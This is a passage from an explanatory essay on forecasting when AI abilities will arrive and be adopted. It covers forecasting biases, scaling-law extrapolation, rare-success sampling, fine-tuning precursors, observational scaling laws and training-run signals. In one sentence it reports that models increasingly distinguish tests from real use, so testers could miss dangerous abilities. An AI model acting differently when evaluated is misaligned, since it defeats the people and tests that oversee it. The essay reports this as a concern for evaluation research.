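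Wagenaar and Han Timmers found in 1978 that showing people more points from the series didn't help either. The bias also appears outside the laboratory. In 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to see the early spread of the coronavirus as linear, and that correcting this increased their support for social distancing.

Time horizons show how much the bias could matter. The record was one hour in February 2025 and 5.3 hours that November. Extending those two points in a straight line gives about 12 hours at the end of 2026, while steady doubling gives about 62. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in February 2026.

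But this bias probably explains few of the errors in published AI forecasts, because forecasters tend to use formulas or logarithmic charts. Cotra, for example, was choosing between exponential trends. The bias is more likely to affect a manager who tried an agent last year and is guessing how much better it can be by now. Some specialists also expect too much growth. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was 65 percent as fast as predicted, and they later raised this to 75 percent. At 65 percent, something the scenario put a year away would take about 18 months.

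Another common error is to judge a technology's future by its present failures. A failure shows that a model is below the threshold but not how far below. An agent that gets 90 percent of steps right will almost certainly fail five 50-step jobs in a row, and one that gets 95 percent right will do so about two times in three, so someone watching the failures often can't tell which agent it is. If error rates halve every year, the weaker agent needs 2.6 years to reach the programmer's threshold of completing 43 percent of jobs, and the stronger one needs 1.6.

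People are especially likely to read too much into vivid failures. Narayanan likes to play rock-paper-scissors with new models, letting the model choose first, and he wins every time. Some models congratulated him on his skill, apparently without noticing that he had seen their move. The test shows a real gap in what those models understood about their situation, but not how long the gap will last or whether it matters for a paying customer's work. Impressive demonstrations, like those of agents in 2023, mislead people in the opposite direction by making practical use seem closer than it is.

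Once an ability has arrived, people forget how uncertain they were. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When later asked to recall their estimates, many students overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Someone looking back at coding agents may likewise feel that the trend clearly pointed to late 2025, and may pick whichever of Cotra's three doubling times fits best and call it the obvious one. We know how far off she was only because she published her numbers in advance.

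### Remembered jumps and forgotten promises

A sceptic could object that sudden jumps seem common and unpredictable only because people pick out the examples afterwards. Coding agents and ChatGPT make good stories, but people rarely talk about abilities that improved a little every year or were always about to arrive. A fair count would also include the agents that people expected within a week of GPT-4 and the million robotaxis that Tesla was supposed to have in 2020.

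The objection is strong because selecting cases after the fact can make even perfectly calibrated forecasters look wrong. Suppose they consider 100 possible uses of AI and give each a 10 percent chance of becoming practical within a year. Ten of them do, as the forecasts implied. A writer who examines only those ten will conclude that the forecasters were far too cautious, because they gave a 10 percent chance to things that all happened, while a writer who examines only the most hyped of the other 90 will conclude that they were too optimistic.

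Selection can't account for everything, because the tournaments and surveys chose their benchmark questions in advance and the results were still mostly higher than forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, except those of AI company leaders, which were slightly too fast. But these records consist largely of scores and milestones, with few forecasts of when people would change how they work, so the objection remains serious for the dates that matter most here.

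Companies sometimes announce such dates, but it is hard to judge whether they have met them. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met this goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figure of 46 percent for unaided tasks of two to four hours was published two months later. The two reports are compatible because the definition gives no success rate and allows human direction. If it had required a success rate of 80 percent, OpenAI might not have met its goal.

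To test such forecasts fairly, organisers would list possible uses before anyone knows which will succeed, including dull ones and ones that most people expect to fail. They would set a criterion for each use, for example that a third of bookkeepers let an agent reconcile accounts each week, at a stated price and rate of serious errors. Forecasters would give a full range of dates. They would also state separately how fast they expect the models to improve and what level they think the use requires, so that the organisers could later tell which estimate was wrong. The organisers would compare the results with those of a simple rule, such as extending last year's trend to a fixed threshold.

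Anyone scoring forecasts of when AI will be put to practical use also has to count the uses that have not arrived. Two years after the forecasts are made, the only known arrival dates are the early ones, so averaging the errors on those alone would make the forecasts look too late. A better test is whether the share of uses that have arrived by then matches the share that the forecasts implied.

Cotra's January post includes a short list of this kind. She named five things AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five it probably would not, with about 80 percent confidence in each. She thought AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party but not a wedding for 100 guests. In mathematics, she expected it to solve the hardest problem at that summer's Olympiad, which it did. She did not expect it to write a publishable paper for a leading journal from scratch, but the solutions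 to open problems that autumn went well beyond that.

Ten predictions are too few to grade a forecaster. Someone whose true accuracy was only 65 percent would still get at least eight of ten right about a quarter of the time, even if the outcomes were independent. Her predictions are linked, because one much better model could settle several of them at once. A convincing test would need to run for years and cover many more uses, from occupations with different tools and consequences of error.

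## Tests that could give early warning

Cotra based her ten predictions on her judgement of where AI was heading. Researchers have also looked for measurable changes in existing models that precede a new ability. Several of these methods have worked, mostly for predicting a short way ahead and for abilities that someone had already thought to test.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

The best-known success dates from before GPT-4's release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast the model's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained in the same way with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI registered the forecasts before training finished. It took the logarithm of each model's success rate on each problem and averaged the results. With its sign reversed, this average fell with computation C along a power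 law:

−average log(success rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are constants estimated from the small models. Suppose the left-hand side is 3 for a model with a thousandth of the planned computation, which means a typical success rate of 5 percent. If k is 0.2, the planned model should reach about 47 percent. It will reach 34 percent if k is really 0.15, or 59 percent if k is 0.25.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. But the method only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, so it can't forecast abilities that small models lack completely, which are the ones most likely to surprise people.

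Extrapolation can also get the direction wrong. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a gamble without being swayed by its outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Later tests on open models suggest a shorter range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasts were useful when the smaller models were trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation, and unreliable below that. If developers quadruple their training computation every year, a hundredfold gap still gives more than three years of warning. But this holds only while developers keep the same training method. The 2021 extrapolation for the MATH benchmark failed because they changed it.

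### Counting rare successes

A model may already have an ability that an ordinary test is too small to detect. If it solves each problem once in 1,000 tries, its chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. A model that succeeds ten times as often would still score zero 37 percent of the time. At the lower rate, testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

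Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore kept sampling answers to each problem until one or two were right, up to a limit of 100,000. Dividing the number of right answers by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the success rate. They trained two series of models on different data, fitted a curve to those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion:

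| Test | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The forecasts are impressive for such low rates, although the last is 19 percent too high. They don't extend far beyond the data, since the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much computation as the largest model behind the forecast. The team did not test models above 10 billion parameters. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the rare real successes.

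Some abilities improved faster than the fitted formula allows. This happened on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several ways of solving a task, and that a method that is useless in small models may improve faster with size. In this invented example, the model's success rate is that of its better method:

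| Relative model size | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | 0.85% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 53% |

The curve fitted to the two smallest models predicts a success rate of 4.9 percent at size 1,000, which is wrong by a factor of more than ten. More samples would not correct this prediction, because the small models' successes come from the first method. This explanation fits the team's data, but the team did not examine the models' internals to confirm it.

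Repeated attempts can also show what the strongest models are close to doing reliably. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29 percent of the benchmark's problems in one run and 46 percent at least once in 32 runs. Across all the models and runs that Epoch AI had collected, 57 percent of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that further attempts by the same models would not raise that figure above 70 percent. These records help explain a later model's gains, which reflect greater reliability if they come mostly from problems that earlier models solved occasionally, and a new ability if they come from problems that none of them had solved.

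Epoch AI also picked ten unsolved problems and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and every attempt failed. This rules out GPT-5 being able to solve many of them easily, but not rare successes. If GPT-5 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, all 1,000 attempts would still fail 37 percent of the time.

Test results also depend on how much computation testers allow per answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared results at different budgets on seven benchmarks. The budgets that published tests typically use left substantial performance unmeasured on FrontierMath, on a broad set of expert-level questions and on cybersecurity tasks, but much less on two software engineering benchmarks. Testing with a budget that ordinary users can't yet afford may therefore show what they will be able to do once prices fall.

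A related method forecasts what an existing model will do once many more people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a given behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest probability rose predictably as they added queries, so they could forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A company can use this method to get warning about a model it is about to release, but the method doesn't forecast the next model's abilities.

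### Training small models on the task

Sometimes a model does no better than chance even over many attempts. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on examples of a task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so with less pretraining, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. The more examples the team used for fine-tuning, the earlier this happened.

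They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and recorded the loss at which each version began to improve. They then fitted

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and k, α and C are constants. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

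The team checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the more advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked:

| Test | Lead in training computation | Time, if computation quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 12 months |
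| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A year's notice would be useful to a company or regulator, but better training methods could shorten it. The forecasts are also imprecise. When the team applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored almost zero, it put the threshold 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter version. Reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the loss changes the required size by a factor of nearly three. The team could not check this forecast because doing so would have required a larger model trained on the same data.

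Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters. It also requires solved examples, so testers must decide in advance which ability to look for and be able to show what success looks like. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

### Predicting one ability from others

Outsiders usually can't train a series of models, but they can compare the ones that companies have published. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on a set of common benchmarks. Three factors explained about 97 percent of the variation in scores. The first, a general ability, explained nearly 80 percent by itself. The second mainly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

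Within each family, the factors rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same computation, but the factors put them all on a common scale. The team then predicted the success rate p on a new task from a model's three factors:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

If the logarithm of the odds of success rises by 1.5 with every tenfold increase in training computation, a success rate of 2 percent would become 8, 29 and 65 percent after successive tenfold increases. The last two steps look like a jump, although the log-odds rise steadily. Having results from dozens of models makes the sharp rise easier to anticipate.

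Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It accurately predicted scores on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, and did much better than a forecast from training computation alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts remained accurate. This check is stronger evidence than a good fit to old results, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to match models that didn't exist yet.

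The team also used weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, and scores on programming tests contributed heavily to the forecast. That result is encouraging for anticipating coding agents, but the team tested its predictions only on GPT-4 for one agent benchmark and on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for another.

This method forecasts the level of general ability at which a new skill should appear, so anyone who wants a date also has to forecast when models will reach that level. It needs a few models that already do slightly better than chance on the task. The factors also depend on benchmarks, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that models often reach the maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years, after which those benchmarks can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

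### Signals inside a training run

All these methods compare models or checkpoints to predict what a more capable model will do. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Levi Howe, instead tries to predict when an ability will appear in a single training run. In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Howe used the strength of the attention head that records the previous word to predict when each model would learn to continue a repeated sequence.

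The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The signal came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 percent of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change was already under way.

Howe also trained models that could not learn the ability, either because the data contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. The signal raised no false alarms in these runs. Howe then designed a language in which keeping track of the previous word was useful for another reason, and the signal raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn to copy. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in the model's copying. Across all the experiments, the corrected rule raised no false alarms in 33 runs where the model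 could not learn to copy, though the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 percent and produce that result by chance.

Howe fixed the rule before training new models for the blind tests. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. But other experiments showed that halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between signal and ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the signal appeared. That rule was right in all five runs of a third blind test.

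The method has not been tested at frontier scale, as Howe acknowledges. It covers one ability, and researchers had already identified that ability's internal precursor. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that people worry about. A company training a frontier model also has only one run, and cannot compare it with matching runs in which the ability is impossible. Even if the ratio held, the warning would be short. In a 100-day run, the signal for an ability that appeared on day 50 would come around day 42, and only the developer would see it.

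Howe's failed attempts are a reason to be wary of less careful studies. In earlier experiments on grokking, one internal signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it gave false alarms on new runs, and it turned out that it had mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training set-up.

### Changing tests and missing data

Outsiders have little data for forecasting frontier models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, so any trend fitted between the two relies on very few points. Computation estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026, and none of the 35 open models had a time horizon.

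Changes to the tests also cause problems. METR's new tasks, for example, made its trend steeper. For seven systems that METR measured on both its old and new tasks, each doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (interval 1.02 to 1.39). Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent difference would require about 31 systems measured on both versions.

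METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These results share tasks and methods, so a flaw in METR's approach would affect all of them. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Costa chose the systems partly for this analysis, so the percentages describe the audit's sample and not the whole field. AI companies may have much better private records.

Errors in a benchmark can also distort a warning. When Epoch AI estimated how much of FrontierMath was within reach, it allowed for errors in 10 percent of the problems, a figure it considered cautious. Eight months later, it released an update that addressed errors in 42 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Such errors may explain why some problems seemed beyond every model.

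Models may also behave differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability even with a well-designed benchmark.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could help by making the forecasts themselves. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. Cassi's system searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024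 and extrapolates from them.

Success on general questions may not carry over to predicting breakthroughs. Wu, Lu and colleagues (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, May 2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. On advances after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79 percent of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49 percent of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent.

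GPT-5.4 also predicted dates that were 9.5 months too late on average. Some of this lateness comes from selection, because the list includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Selection doesn't explain the yes-or-no results, because those questions included altered claims that were false.

GPT-5.4 was the newest model in the study, and stronger ones have since appeared. More information from before the events improved the models' forecasts but did not remove the errors. For now, AI systems look more useful for suggesting which abilities to test than for predicting when those abilities will arrive.

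### Warning that people will start to use an ability

Sampling, fine-tuning and the other methods can show that a model will soon succeed at a task some of the time, but they can't show when people will start delegating the task to it.

The most direct way to anticipate when people will start using AI for a task is to keep a list of real tasks that AI has failed and retry them with every new model. Testers would record the success rate, the cost and the time people spend checking the results, then compare these with the levels at which delegation becomes worthwhile. In the bookkeeping example, testers would have found success rates of 30, 46 and 62 percent in three yearly tests. A straight line through those results crosses the 75 percent threshold about ten months after the third test. Testers could have made that forecast almost three years before most of the profession noticed.

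Such tests need more attempts than most individual users will make. With 50 attempts and a true success rate of 62 percent, the measured rate could easily be 13 points too high or too low, an error equal to nearly a year's progress in this example. With 400 attempts, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. A professional association could run the test once and publish the result for all its members.

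Usage data can show whether people have begun to act on an improvement. Signs include users delegating longer jobs, correcting the results less often and returning to AI after giving up on it. Users may also refuse to do some jobs without AI, as happened in METR's follow-up trial.

But these figures are easy to misread. People may make fewer corrections because they have stopped checking. Low use can also reflect a bad product, as when few ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model from the menu. Repeated trials help tell these explanations apart. If an agent does well in the trials but hardly anyone uses it, the likely obstacles are price, access or awareness, and use could rise quickly once those are removed.

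The RAND report recommends agreeing in advance on events that would make planners reconsider their assumptions. One example, an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks, concerns what AI can do. Another, AI systems automating more than half of AI research, concerns how AI is used. A planner who watched only for the first could expect the second too early or too late.

The coding agents of 2025 are a good test case for these ideas. Researchers could collect tasks that agents failed that February, run them on each model released up to November, and check whether the results available by summer would have predicted the change in programmers' habits that winter. They should do the same for occupations where no such change followed, to measure how often the method gives false alarms.
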